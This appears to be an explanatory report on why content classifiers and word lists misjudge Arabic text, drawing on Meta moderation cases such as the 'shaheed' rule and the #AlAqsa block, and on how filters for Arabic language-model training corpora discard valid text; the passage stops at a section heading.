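# Errors of Arabic content classifiers and what they warn about filtering AI training data

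## How content classifiers work and why Arabic is hard for them

Social media companies and developers of language models want to remove some of the text they handle, but there is too much for people to read, so they leave most of the sorting to software. The main tool is the classifier, a program that scores how well a text fits a category such as hate speech, spam or well-written prose. Companies combine classifiers with simpler tools, mainly lists of banned words and fixed rules about the form of a text. Platforms use the results to decide which posts stay up, while model developers use them to choose the documents a model learns from, sometimes also to make the model safer or shape its values.

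Content classifiers make characteristic mistakes on Arabic, a language that more than 400 million people use daily. Platforms have removed religious, political and everyday Arabic speech that broke none of their rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made the best-known errors of this kind in May 2021. Model developers have found similar errors in their own corpora. The Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, warns that rules tuned on English web text silently discard large amounts of valid Arabic. People have measured such errors, but their effect on a finished model is largely inferred, because no study has yet traced an Arabic filter error to a changed value in a trained model.

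### One post in a moderation system

*Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation, concerns a series of pictures posted on Instagram in November 2021. The account was devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture, and each picture showed a word that people use to insult men they regard as effeminate, such as *zamel*. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the user did not condone the words and wanted to reclaim them.

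Meta keeps separate lists of slurs for separate "markets", which it defines as combinations of countries and languages or dialects. It routed this post to its Arabic and Maghreb (north-west African) markets, using signals such as location and the dialect detected in the content. *Zamel* was on the list. Meta's policy permits a slur when the speaker condemns, discusses or reclaims it, but a list of words can't show whether this exception applies, because that depends on context. Human moderators applied the list in this case, but software can do the same look-up. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes rule-based tools that flag any post containing certain words.

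The decision mentions no classifier score for this post. Where Meta does use a classifier, two systems work in sequence, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). A model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech. A separate enforcement system uses that prediction to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. A threshold is the score above which the system takes one of these actions. For example, a platform might delete posts that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a person. The Oversight Board notes that Meta's systems also consider how severe the possible violation is and how fast the post is spreading.

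The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* describes a later case in which classifiers acted without human review. In November 2023 a user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, with a caption in Arabic and English condemning the attack. Meta's automated systems removed it as graphic content, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules. Meta reversed the decision only after the Board had picked the case. The disputed rule concerned what the video showed, so the case is weak evidence about how classifiers handle Arabic text. It is better evidence about how they handle context, because Meta conceded that even if the video broke the letter of the rule, it should have stayed up behind a warning screen, since the user had shared it to raise awareness.

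Human moderators disagreed about the slur post. Within three hours two users had reported it, one for nudity and the other for sexual solicitation. One moderator left it up, but another, handling the other report, removed it as hate speech. The user who posted it appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Then someone reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it, and a fifth rejected the user's second appeal. All five were fluent Arabic speakers. Meta could not explain the errors because it does not require moderators to record their reasons. The user then appealed to the Board. Before the Board selected the case, a Meta employee happened to flag the post for internal review, and Meta restored it. The Board called the removal a clear error. Such errors are usually called over-enforcement, which means removing content or penalizing accounts when the platform's own rules do not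 justify it.

Meta is now replacing parts of this setup. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces newer systems that handle regional slang better and cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. Users can still appeal. Meta reports early results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but doesn't break them down by language.

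### One web page in a training corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A pretraining filter is any rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the pretraining corpus. Suppose a filter is applied to a thread from an Egyptian web forum, written in dialect, with some replies in Latin letters.

The forum thread first has to count as Arabic. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes how an Arabic model was built. Its data pipeline starts with Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages whose metadata lists up to three detected languages for each page. The pipeline keeps a page if Arabic is one of the three, and it uses a quick check for Arabic letters to discard pages in other scripts. The forum thread would pass, but a thread of Arabic written entirely in Latin letters would fail the letter check.

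The next filters are rules about form, which compare simple measurements with limits. The Arabic filter in *Jais 3* has 23 rules, covering features such as the number of words, their average length, the proportion of Arabic characters, the count of common function words, repeated lines, and navigation phrases left over from website menus. The filter also includes a list of adult web addresses and a list of bad words. Limits that suit one language can be wrong for another, so the pipeline in *FineWeb2* (2025), a very large multilingual dataset, adapts them to the statistics of each language. Even so, datasets designed by hand by language experts sometimes produced better models.

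A classifier usually gives a quality score to each page that passes the rules. *AQL-Lite* (2026), another Arabic pipeline, stores each document with a quality score, a safety score and an estimated probability that the text is in the formal standard language. In practice, the meaning of "quality" depends on the examples the classifier learned from. The developer sets a threshold and removes documents that do not meet it.

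Toxicity filters work in the same way as quality filters, and developers build them with the same tools. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) lists hand-written rules and small trained classifiers as the usual tools for filtering toxicity.

Alignment data filtering means removing training text to make a model safer or to shape its values, and its oldest form is the removal of toxic text. A model learns to imitate the text it is trained on, so a model trained on less abuse should produce less of it. The same reasoning applies to dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for making weapons, and to attitudes that a developer does not want the model to learn. Later training can teach a model to refuse a request without removing the underlying knowledge, whereas filtering aims to prevent the model from learning the knowledge or attitude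 in the first place. If the filter removes acceptable text by mistake, the model is never trained on that text either.

Deduplication removes near-copies. The standard method, MinHash, cuts each document into short overlapping strings, turns the set of strings into a compact signature, and groups documents whose signatures suggest a large overlap. Overlap is the number of strings two documents share, divided by the number of distinct strings in both together. For most sources, *Jais 3* used strings of 13 characters and treated documents as candidate duplicates at an overlap of about 0.85. *AQL-Lite* keeps one document from each group, partly based on its quality score, so an error in that score can count twice. The Tahakom pipeline removes duplicates before its model-based filters run, and *AQL-Lite* removes them afterwards.

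Nearly every part of this pipeline has a counterpart on the platform, but corpus building has no equivalent of the user who objects to a decision. Meta detects a post's language and dialect to decide where to route it, and a corpus builder detects a page's language to decide whether to admit it. Both use word lists, and both use a threshold to decide when to act on a classifier's score. Meta also does something similar to deduplication. It keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have already ruled on, and software acts on each new copy.

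### Counting the errors

Any of these tools can flag acceptable posts or miss posts that break the rules, and the standard measures track these two errors separately. For example, a hypothetical classifier might check 10,000 posts, 200 of which break the rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable posts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

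The base rate is the share of all texts that are violations, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of violations that the system flags, 160 of 200, or 80%. A false positive is an acceptable text that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts flagged, 490 of 9,800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are violations, 160 of 650, or about 25%. Because acceptable texts far outnumber violations, a classifier that wrongly flags only one acceptable text in twenty can still be wrong in about three of every four flags.

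Published reports sometimes mix up these measures. The *Jais 3* developers found that the default deduplication setting would have removed 2,177 records from one dataset "with a 99.95% false-positive rate". That percentage is the share of flagged records that were flagged wrongly, so precision was 0.05%. Another figure in the same report implies that the dataset held roughly 85,000 records, which puts the false positive rate, as defined above, at about 2.6%.

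For training corpora, developers more often report a removal rate, the share of documents of a given kind that a filter discards. A removal rate alone does not show how many documents were discarded by mistake, so someone has to read them. If every document in the sample is acceptable, the removal rate equals the false positive rate.

### What is difficult about written Arabic

Arabic is a family of varieties, and a classifier that works on one may do badly on another. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written variety shared across Arab countries and used in news and official documents. Dialectal Arabic consists of the regional spoken varieties, which people now also write online. "I want" is *urīd* in MSA, but *ʿāyiz* in Egypt, *biddī* in the Levant and *bghīt* in Morocco. Classical Arabic, the language of the Quran and of older scholarship, has its own vocabulary and conventions.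 A hadith, a report of the Prophet's words or deeds, often opens with *ḥaddathanā* ("he narrated to us") and a long chain of narrators' names, with little or no punctuation.

Meta told the Oversight Board in 2023 that it had a bullying classifier for "General Language Arabic". The case before the Board concerned a post mocking a Syrian activist after a beating, which had stayed up despite several reports and without human review. The Board worried in its decision that Meta's enforcement was not sensitive enough to differences between dialects. The error was a missed violation, so poor dialect coverage need not always lead to over-enforcement.

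Many people also write dialect in Latin letters and digits, which is called Arabizi. The digits stand for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks, so *ʿāyiz* becomes *3ayez*. A word list in Arabic script cannot match Arabizi, and a rule requiring a high proportion of Arabic characters rejects it.

Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels. Writers can add them with diacritics, small marks above or below the letters, but mostly do so in religious, classical and teaching texts. Without the marks, different words can look alike. The letters *q-t-l* can spell *qatala* ("he killed"), *qutila* ("he was killed") or *qatl* ("killing"), and only the rest of the sentence shows whether the subject killed or was killed. A program that compares characters also treats a word with diacritics and the same word without them as different strings, so software has to strip the marks before comparing.

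Arabic attaches short words such as "and", "for" and "the" to neighbouring words as clitics, so "and for the customer", *wa-li-z-zabūn*, is a single written word. A list that matches only whole words will miss a banned term with a clitic in front of it, so developers make the matching allow for clitics. But in the *Jais 3* pipeline, a bad-word list that allowed for clitics began to match inside ordinary words, including *zabūn*, "customer".

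Finally, Arabic speakers use religious formulas in everyday speech, even when they are not discussing religion. People add *in shāʾ Allāh* ("God willing") to almost any statement about the future. *Allāhu akbar* ("God is greatest") is part of daily prayer, and people also say it in joy, grief or alarm. Armed groups use it in their videos. A classifier trained on the phrase mainly in examples of extremist content could well score a prayer too high for extremism. The word *shahīd* ("martyr"), the subject of a long-disputed Meta rule, carries a similar risk. Scripture also complicates the preparation of training data. When the *Jais 3* developers searched their training data for passages that also occurred in their test questions, the matches included Quranic verses and hadith across thousands of documents. The developers had to exempt these passages by hand.

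### Who finds out about a mistake

When a platform deletes a post, it can notify the user, who can appeal, and the appeals can be counted. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals from people whose content it had removed under its hate-speech rules, according to the Oversight Board. If many appeals succeed, that can reveal a faulty tool. After a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of Meta's matching banks, 215 users appealed against the resulting removals, and 98% of them won. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

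Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between platforms and users in the European Union. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Where the centre could review removed content, it overturned the platform's decision in 52% of cases. This is not an error rate for all removals, because users choose which ones to contest. Companies can also demote a post without telling its author, so not everything they do is visible. The slur post was rescued because an employee happened to notice it, and the Board pointed out that this is much less likely to happen with content in languages other than English.

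When a developer drops a document from a training corpus, any record of the removal exists only in the developer's own files. Nobody notifies the author, who probably does not know that a crawler copied the page and sees no change to it online. People who later use the model cannot see which texts are missing from its training, and they have no one to appeal to. Mistaken removals are discovered only if the developer keeps records and reads them. *AQL-Lite* logs how much text its deduplication step removes, which helps an auditor see the size of a loss but not the quality of the lost text. The *Jais 3* developers went further and accepted a filter's settings only after inspecting samples of what it kept and what it removed, which is how they came across *zabūn*.

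## Lists of banned words and names

Word lists take little computing power to run and are easy to change, and anyone can read one to see what it bans. But software has to prepare Arabic text before comparing it with a list, and that preparation adds errors.

### How software matches a word

The letters *f-r-j* can spell *faraj*, which means relief from hardship and is also a man's name. They can also spell *farj*, which means the vulva or, in religious law, the genitals of either sex. A developer might put *f-r-j* on a list of obscene words and then run the software on text containing *lil-faraj*, "for relief", written with its vowel marks.

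The software first normalises the text, giving each word one standard spelling. It deletes diacritics and merges characters that look alike but have different computer codes. *Arabic Stable LM* (Alyafeai, Pieler and colleagues, 2024), a report on a small Arabic language model, describes a merging step of this kind. Normalising lets one list entry catch every spelling of a word, but it also deletes the only marks that distinguish *faraj* from *farj*.

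Next the software strips clitics, here "for" and "the", which leaves *f-r-j*. But the letters of a clitic can also belong to the word itself, as with the *w* that means "and" but is also the first letter of *walad*, "boy". Search engines face the same difficulty, and *Effects of Stop Words Elimination for Arabic Information Retrieval* (2017) notes that prefixed letters may change what an Arabic word means. The *Jais 3* developers ran into a related problem with *zabūn*.

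The software then searches for the listed strings, using a rule for where a word begins and ends. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, once hosted code for filtering C4, a large corpus of English web pages. That code counts a banned string as a match if neither of the characters beside it is a letter from *a* to *z*. In English, those characters are usually spaces or punctuation. But Arabic letters are also outside the range *a* to *z*, so on Arabic text the same code would find *f-r-j* inside *mutafarrijīn* ("spectators"). The code was written for English, and developers of Arabic corpora may well have used a different rule.

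After finding a match, some programs mask only the word and leave the rest of the text in place. The documentation of *bad-word-ar*, a small package for web programmers, shows the phrase "God curses you" with the verb replaced by asterisks. People use the phrase as an insult, but the same verb appears in the Quran (29:25), in a verse about people who will curse one another on the Day of Resurrection.

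### The word "shaheed"

Until 2024 Meta removed any post it found that used *shaheed*, its spelling of *shahīd*, to refer to someone on its list of dangerous people. The list includes members of hate groups, the perpetrators of certain attacks, and people whom the US government designates as terrorists. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024), the word did not break any rule on its own or when it referred to anyone else.

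Meta based the rule on an English translation. In its request for the Oversight Board's advice, Meta (2023) explained that it translated *shaheed* as "martyr" and counted it as praise because "martyr" usually has positive connotations in English. Its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals prohibited praise of listed people.

People use the Arabic word *shahīd* for more than praise. It can refer to soldiers who die for their country, bystanders killed in political violence, and victims of accidents and natural disasters. In some Muslim communities it is also a first name or surname. Meta's rule also covered three related forms, including *shahāda*, which can mean martyrdom, testimony, a school certificate or the Muslim declaration of faith. A court report on a listed person's testimony could therefore contain both things the rule looked for, a reference to a listed person and a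 covered word.

Meta normally allows people to mention listed individuals to report on them, condemn them or discuss them neutrally, but it did not extend this exception to *shaheed*. It acknowledged that it removed "presumably benign content" as a result. One example was a reporter's mention of a place whose name included both the word and a listed person's name. Another was neutral news reporting in countries where custom requires the word, such as Pakistan, where journalists use it for listed people without agreeing with their views. Each removal brought a severe strike, and users could lose their accounts after repeated strikes. Pages, the type of Facebook account that news outlets use, reached the strike limits sooner than personal profiles.

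It is hard to say how many removals were mistakes. Meta estimated that *shaheed* accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms, but according to a footnote, it based this on staff feedback, not statistical analysis. Meta also examined content it had reviewed between November 2021 and January 2022, and found that the word made up the largest single category of removals under its dangerous-organisations policy. This is better evidence of scale, though the category includes posts that did praise terrorists. The Oversight Board later said in a press statement that millions of users had unfairly lost content, but it gave no calculation.

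Meta had tried to revise the rule in 2020. It consulted 44 outside experts and organisations but could not agree on a replacement, so in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. The Board was finishing its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and it delayed publication to check whether its advice would still apply during the war that followed.

In March 2024 the Oversight Board recommended ending the blanket ban. Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person *shaheed*, the Board advised, only if the post breaks some other rule or contains one of three signals of violence:

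- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or should do so
- a reference to an attack on Meta's list of designated events

Even then, Meta should leave the post up if it reports on the person, condemns them or discusses them neutrally.

Digital rights groups had wanted this outcome. Ahmad, Allen and colleagues (2023) had told the Board in *Comment on Meta’s Approach to the Term “Shaheed”* that treating the word as praise undermined free expression, and Access Now's *A step in the right direction* welcomed the opinion. CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, thought Meta was already too lenient. Cohen Montemayor (2023) reported in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2023-01* that CyberWell's analysts had checked 300 Facebook posts, and that some posts that praised listed people and used the word *shaheed* were still online. CyberWell's *Shaheed*,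 published after the opinion, describes the Board as loosening the rule on glorifying violence.

CyberWell's posts show that Meta missed violations, but not how often, because CyberWell's software had selected them as likely to be antisemitic. They also don't show that a blanket ban is the remedy, since the ban was already in force when Meta missed them. Meta's more practical objection to a narrower rule was that a post often does not reveal why its author chose a word, and a photograph of a listed man holding a gun can accompany either a tribute or a neutral report. But Meta had no concrete data linking this kind of speech to real-world violence, so nobody could say how much the ban improved safety.

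The Board's opinion did not bind Meta, though it had to reply within 60 days. Meta had proposed six signals of violence, so it first tested the Board's shorter list on real posts from the countries where the word is most common. It concluded from the initial results that three signals were enough to catch the most harmful content, and on 2 July 2024 it committed to adopting the new rule in full. Meta declined to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language, so outsiders still can't check how well its software applies the rule to Arabic.

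After the change, the Board's data team counted the posts on Facebook and Instagram that contained *shaheed* and had more than 50,000 views. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the daily number rose by 19.5%. The rise is consistent with Meta having stopped removing acceptable posts, but a before-and-after count cannot establish the cause. The count covered a time of war, and people use the word more often when more people are dying. A change in how Meta ranks posts could also have pushed more of them past 50,000 views.

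Even if the new rule caused the whole increase, the figure doesn't show what kind of speech came back. The count includes both references to listed people and other uses of the word, which Meta had always allowed. It doesn't separate news from praise, and it omits posts with smaller audiences. A comparison over the same weeks with a similar word that Meta had never restricted would have given some idea of how much of the rise the news caused.

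### Bad rules, bad entries and bad matches

If a newspaper reported on the funeral of a listed man and called him *shaheed*, Meta's old rule required the report's removal. Software that removed it was working correctly, and the fault lay in the rule. If the software removed a post about a footballer whose surname is Shaheed because it wrongly matched him to someone on the list, the fault lay in the software, since the rule allowed the post. Strictly speaking, only the footballer's case is over-enforcement, although Meta also used that word for the effects of the rule.

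If Meta audits its decisions against its own rules, it will count the funeral report as a correct removal. A system could score perfectly on such an audit and still delete a great deal of journalism. Better software would not fix this, and might delete more news because it would miss fewer of the posts that the rule covers. Meta also trains classifiers on its reviewers' decisions, so a classifier can learn a bad rule even when the reviewers applied it correctly.

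The list can also contain a mistake. On 7 May 2021 Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, and many people posted about the mosque under the hashtag #AlAqsa. Meta was hiding the hashtag from search results, and by 11 May users were reporting that it had been blocked.

In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, a review commissioned by Meta, the consultancy BSR (2022) attributed the block to a person rather than an algorithm. An employee in Meta's outsourced services had been taking terms from an updated US Treasury Department list, which included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The employee added #AlAqsa to Meta's list of blocked hashtags.

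The software then hid what was on its list. A rule against hashtags for terrorist groups would not have covered the mosque. The mistake was in the list entry, which left out the part of the name that distinguishes the group from the mosque. BSR blamed a lack of oversight at Meta. Meta published the reason for the error on 12 May, a day after the reports.

### Word lists in training corpora

The best-known list in corpus building is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the image library Shutterstock made to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Its compilers asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They conceded that the answer varies between cultures and that they had to guess. A cautious guess does little harm in search suggestions, because users can still type the word themselves.

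Google used the English list much more drastically. When it built C4, it removed every page that contained even one of the words. Based on the sizes that the Hugging Face dataset card gives for the corpus with and without this filter, the filter removed about 28.5 million of 393 million pages, or 7%. Those pages held about 20% of the data, so they were on average about three times as long as the pages that stayed. This is expected when one match is enough to remove a page, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

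In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the filter had removed and used software to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of removed pages, in which 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

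They then used a model trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each page was written in. The filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These rates don't show how many pages were removed wrongly, and the language labels are rough because a model trained on tweets may misjudge longer texts. Even so, the gap is large, and Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists on web data. They cautioned that many of their analyses might not apply to other languages.

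Shutterstock's list has an Arabic section, which Google probably used to filter mC4, the multilingual version of C4. *mT5* (2020), the report that introduced mC4, describes "removing pages containing bad words", and *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) identifies the list as Shutterstock's. The code for C4, the English corpus, fetches a list based on the text's language.

The size of the Arabic loss is unknown. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 92,455,378 Arabic pages in the main part of mC4, but that figure covers only the pages left after filtering. AllenAI, the research institute that distributes the data, offers a version without the bad-word filter only for English. Anyone repeating the English comparison for Arabic would therefore have to go back to the raw web archive.

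Later corpora built from mC4 can be missing the same pages. CulturaX, another multilingual dataset, combines mC4 with a second web corpus, OSCAR, and Alyafeai and colleagues took most of their Arabic text from CulturaX. A page that the bad-word filter removed from mC4 could reach their model only if OSCAR or another source contained it.

They then removed any CulturaX document that contained at least three phrases from their own list of about 400 Arabic phrases they considered unsafe. They did not apply this filter to their news articles or books. All their cleaning steps together cut the number of CulturaX documents from 74.0 million to 49.9 million, but they do not report how many the phrase list removed.

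Requiring three matches protects short pages much better than long ones. Suppose an ambiguous phrase turns up at random once in every 1,000 words of acceptable writing, and every use counts as a match. A 300-word news item has a 26% chance of containing it at least once, but only about a 0.4% chance of containing it three or more times. For a 10,000-word chapter of religious law, the chance of three or more uses is over 99%. If the three matches must be different phrases, one ambiguous phrase can't remove a page by itself, but a long text is still more likely to contain three.

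One remedy is to measure bad words as a share of all the words on a page. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the builders of a German model did this with Shutterstock's German and English lists. With this rule, the news item and the chapter would get the same score on average, although one stray match would still raise the score more on a very short page.

Developers can also prune the list. *IT5* (2022) describes cleaning the Italian part of mC4 with a hand-picked subset of Shutterstock's words. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose developer deliberately left ambiguous words on the list, such as *zak*, which is an insult but also means "bag". The model had already been through its initial training, and the developer preferred a broad filter to keeping every good page. Pruning an Arabic list requires people who know both the dialects and the religious vocabulary. Shutterstock's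 list no longer has a maintainer, and a successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, warns that its lists still need review by native speakers.

### One banned word on religious pages

The table shows how a list that bans *f-r-j* would affect several kinds of page if each page contained only the form shown and a single match removed it.

| Page | Form on the page | Meaning there | Removed by exact matching | Removed after clitic stripping |
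|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item about a man called Faraj | *faraj* | a name | yes | yes |
| Prayer for relief from hardship | *al-faraj* | relief | no | yes |
| Quran 21:91, on Mary's chastity | *farjahā* | her private parts | no | yes |
| Legal ruling on washing before prayer | *al-farj* | the genitals | no | yes |

Exact matching keeps the three religious pages only because it misses *f-r-j* when "the" is attached before it or "her" after it. If a developer improves the software to handle clitics such as these, it will catch more obscene pages, but it will also remove the prayer, the verse and the ruling.

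Software that restores missing vowels could keep the filter from removing the prayer, since it could distinguish *faraj* from *farj*. The filter would still remove the verse and the ruling, because both use the word in the sense the developer meant to ban. The verse uses it to praise Mary's chastity, and the ruling uses it to explain when a worshipper has to wash again. To keep them, the developer would have to take the word off the list or judge the page as a whole.

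## Errors learned from reviewers, annotators and language models

A trained classifier can use the rest of the page, so in principle it could keep the verse about Mary and remove an obscene joke that uses the same word. It learns from examples that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. If those people misread a certain kind of Arabic, the classifier will probably make the same mistakes, and nobody can find them by checking a word list.

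### How a classifier copies its labels

To train a classifier, a developer collects texts and asks annotators, the people who label data, to mark each one as a violation (1) or acceptable (0). Platforms often have such labels already, because every decision by a human moderator can serve as one. The classifier gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the developer measures how far the score is from the label. A common measure is the cross-entropy loss, where *y* is the label and *p* is the score:

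loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A score of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 if the annotators marked the text as a violation, but 2.3 if they marked it as acceptable. Training gradually adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to lower the total loss over all examples.

If the classifier cannot tell 100 of the texts apart and annotators marked 30 of them as violations, the total loss is lowest when all 100 get a score of 0.3. The score estimates how often annotators would call such a text a violation. That estimate matches how often such texts break the rules only if the annotators are right.

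For example, people in the Levant say *tuʾburnī*, "may you bury me", to those they love, meaning that they hope to die first. If a training set contained 100 harmless posts with this phrase, annotators who know it but are sometimes careless might mark five as threats. The classifier would then learn a score of about 0.05, too low to trigger any action. Annotators from another region who have never heard the phrase might mark 90, and the classifier would learn a score of about 0.9. A classifier can learn misunderstandings because they recur on particular expressions, whereas careless mistakes are spread across all kinds of text.

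Developers usually test a classifier by holding back some of the labelled texts and checking how often it agrees with the labels. This would not reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled the test texts, because the classifier would do well by repeating their misunderstanding. On a platform, a wrong label can be corrected if the user appeals successfully and the company feeds the result back into its training data.

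Developers can reduce such mistakes by choosing annotators who know the dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, built a dataset of YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three people label each comment as sexist or not. At first they accepted anyone who lived in the right country. Some of these participants, including one of a different nationality, labeled comments very differently from everyone else. The researchers then also required annotators to have the right nationality and country of birth.

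Even annotators from the same country often disagreed. The three annotators for a dialect split on 34% of the comments. One Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist, and another called 55% sexist. They probably weren't careless, because all nine annotators in the study got at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments right. They seem to have had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist.

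Most datasets hide such disagreement by keeping only the majority's label. A comment that two of three annotators found sexist gets the same label as one that all three found sexist, and a classifier that agrees with the dissenting annotator is counted as wrong. Developers can instead train on the share of votes, here two-thirds. When Bazaid and Zubiaga tried this, the classifiers generally matched the annotators more closely on disputed comments but less closely on comments where everyone agreed.

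### How examples reach the annotators

Abuse is rare, so a random sample of posts would contain little of it. Many developers therefore search for posts containing abusive keywords and label what they find. This saves money, but the classifier then learns from a distorted sample of how people use those words.

The word *kāfir* ("unbeliever") can be an insult, but it is also a basic term of Islamic theology, and its plural is the title of a chapter of the Quran. Suppose that one in 100 posts containing the word is abusive. A researcher who searches for posts that combine it with common insults might collect 90 abusive posts and ten acceptable ones. A classifier trained on these posts that judged by the word alone would learn to score it as 0.9 likely to be abusive, when the true share is 0.01. A better classifier would also use the surrounding words, but it would have only ten acceptable posts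 to learn from, and these might not include any sermons.

Bazaid and Zubiaga chose 68 videos on subjects that often lead to arguments about women, such as divorce, work and inheritance. They collected all 77,603 comments instead of searching for slurs, so the sexist and acceptable comments came from the same discussions. To find enough sexist comments, they used a small language model to predict which ones were sexist and sampled those more heavily. Comments flagged by the model made up 17% of the full collection and 42% of the sample.

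This method has its own bias, because the sample is less likely to include sexism that the small model cannot recognise. The researchers limited this bias by drawing more than half of the sample from comments the model had not flagged. The final dataset has 6,731 comments, 42% of them labelled sexist by majority vote of the annotators. That share is far higher than on YouTube as a whole, so error rates measured on the dataset may not hold for the platform.

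Arabic datasets also come from few sources. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a review by Bensalem and colleagues of 54 Arabic toxic-language datasets, more than half of which came from Twitter. Tweets are short, so a developer who uses a classifier trained on them to filter web pages or books is applying it to text unlike its training examples.

Many datasets cover a single dialect or leave out difficult cases. Let-Mi, a collection of 6,550 tweets about women, covers only Levantine Arabic, so it cannot be used to test how a classifier would treat Moroccan or Gulf speech. An Algerian dataset includes only comments on which all three annotators agreed. This gives cleaner labels, but a classifier tested on the dataset is not tested on comments that people find hard. In another dataset, only one person labelled each tweet, so any misunderstanding became part of the training data.

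### Meta's moderation in May 2021

BSR's review of Meta is the most detailed public account of such problems in a working system. In May 2021, a dispute over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a war between Israel and Hamas. Many Palestinians complained that Meta was removing or hiding their posts. The Oversight Board asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR, which worked on the review from September 2021 to April 2022.

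BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by Meta's decisions in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also studied internal data on Arabic and Hebrew review cases from the region, on decisions by moderators and software, and on individual removals and account restrictions.

It found over-enforcement in both Arabic and Hebrew, but more in Arabic after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language. It did not give the size of the gap because the data were judged too unreliable to disclose in detail.

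A per-user comparison shows which group lost more posts, but not whether the software was less accurate in one language. Suppose 1,000 Arabic speakers each write 20 acceptable posts about the war, 1,000 Hebrew speakers each write five, and Meta wrongly removes 1% of these posts in each language. The Arabic speakers lose 200 posts and the Hebrew speakers lose 50, although the false positive rate is the same.

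BSR wrote that there was no established "ground truth" for how much content Meta should have removed in Israel and Palestine, because nobody had data on how much content there broke the rules. Its comparison therefore could not account for any difference in violation rates between the two languages.

BSR also found that Meta's software flagged potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. The main reasons it gave were that Meta's rules incorporated legal duties concerning groups the US government designates as terrorists, and that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A classifier scores acceptable posts as well as abusive ones, so even a very good Arabic classifier would have exposed Arabic speakers to a source of mistakes that Hebrew speakers did not face.

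BSR doubted that Meta's Arabic classifier was good at Palestinian Arabic. The dialect is less common than some others, and Meta trained its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. BSR thought the training data "likely reproduces" the mistakes of reviewers who didn't know the language and culture well enough. Meta may also have sent posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. If so, a reviewer's misunderstanding could lead to a post being removed and also train the classifier to remove similar ones. Hebrew reviewers were less likely to have this problem, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel.

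These explanations are plausible, but BSR did not prove them. It called poor routing and higher error rates on Palestinian Arabic "possible root causes" that Meta should investigate, and it gave no error rate for any dialect. It also warned readers not to treat its review as an audit.

Some of the over-enforcement had little to do with classifiers. Cases rose to as much as ten times the usual number on peak days, and Meta had too few Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers. A bad list entry caused the #AlAqsa block. Users whose posts were wrongly removed also got strikes, which made their other posts harder to find and stayed unless they appealed.

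Meta's rules restricted Palestinians more than other users even when moderators applied them correctly. Hamas governed Gaza, and Meta's policy made no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government. A Gazan who praised a Hamas-run ministry for repairing a road could therefore break the rules. BSR noted that terrorism lists around the world focus disproportionately on groups that identify as Muslim. It found no evidence that Meta or its employees had intended to discriminate, but concluded that the company's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

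Meta also missed violations on both sides, leaving up incitement against Israelis, praise of Hamas and hateful posts in Hebrew. BSR thought under-enforcement was greater in Hebrew, mainly because Meta had no Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff shortly before the war. Meta also removed some acceptable posts by Israelis. Because Meta had no measure of missed violations, BSR was less certain about them than about wrongful removals.

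### What Meta changed

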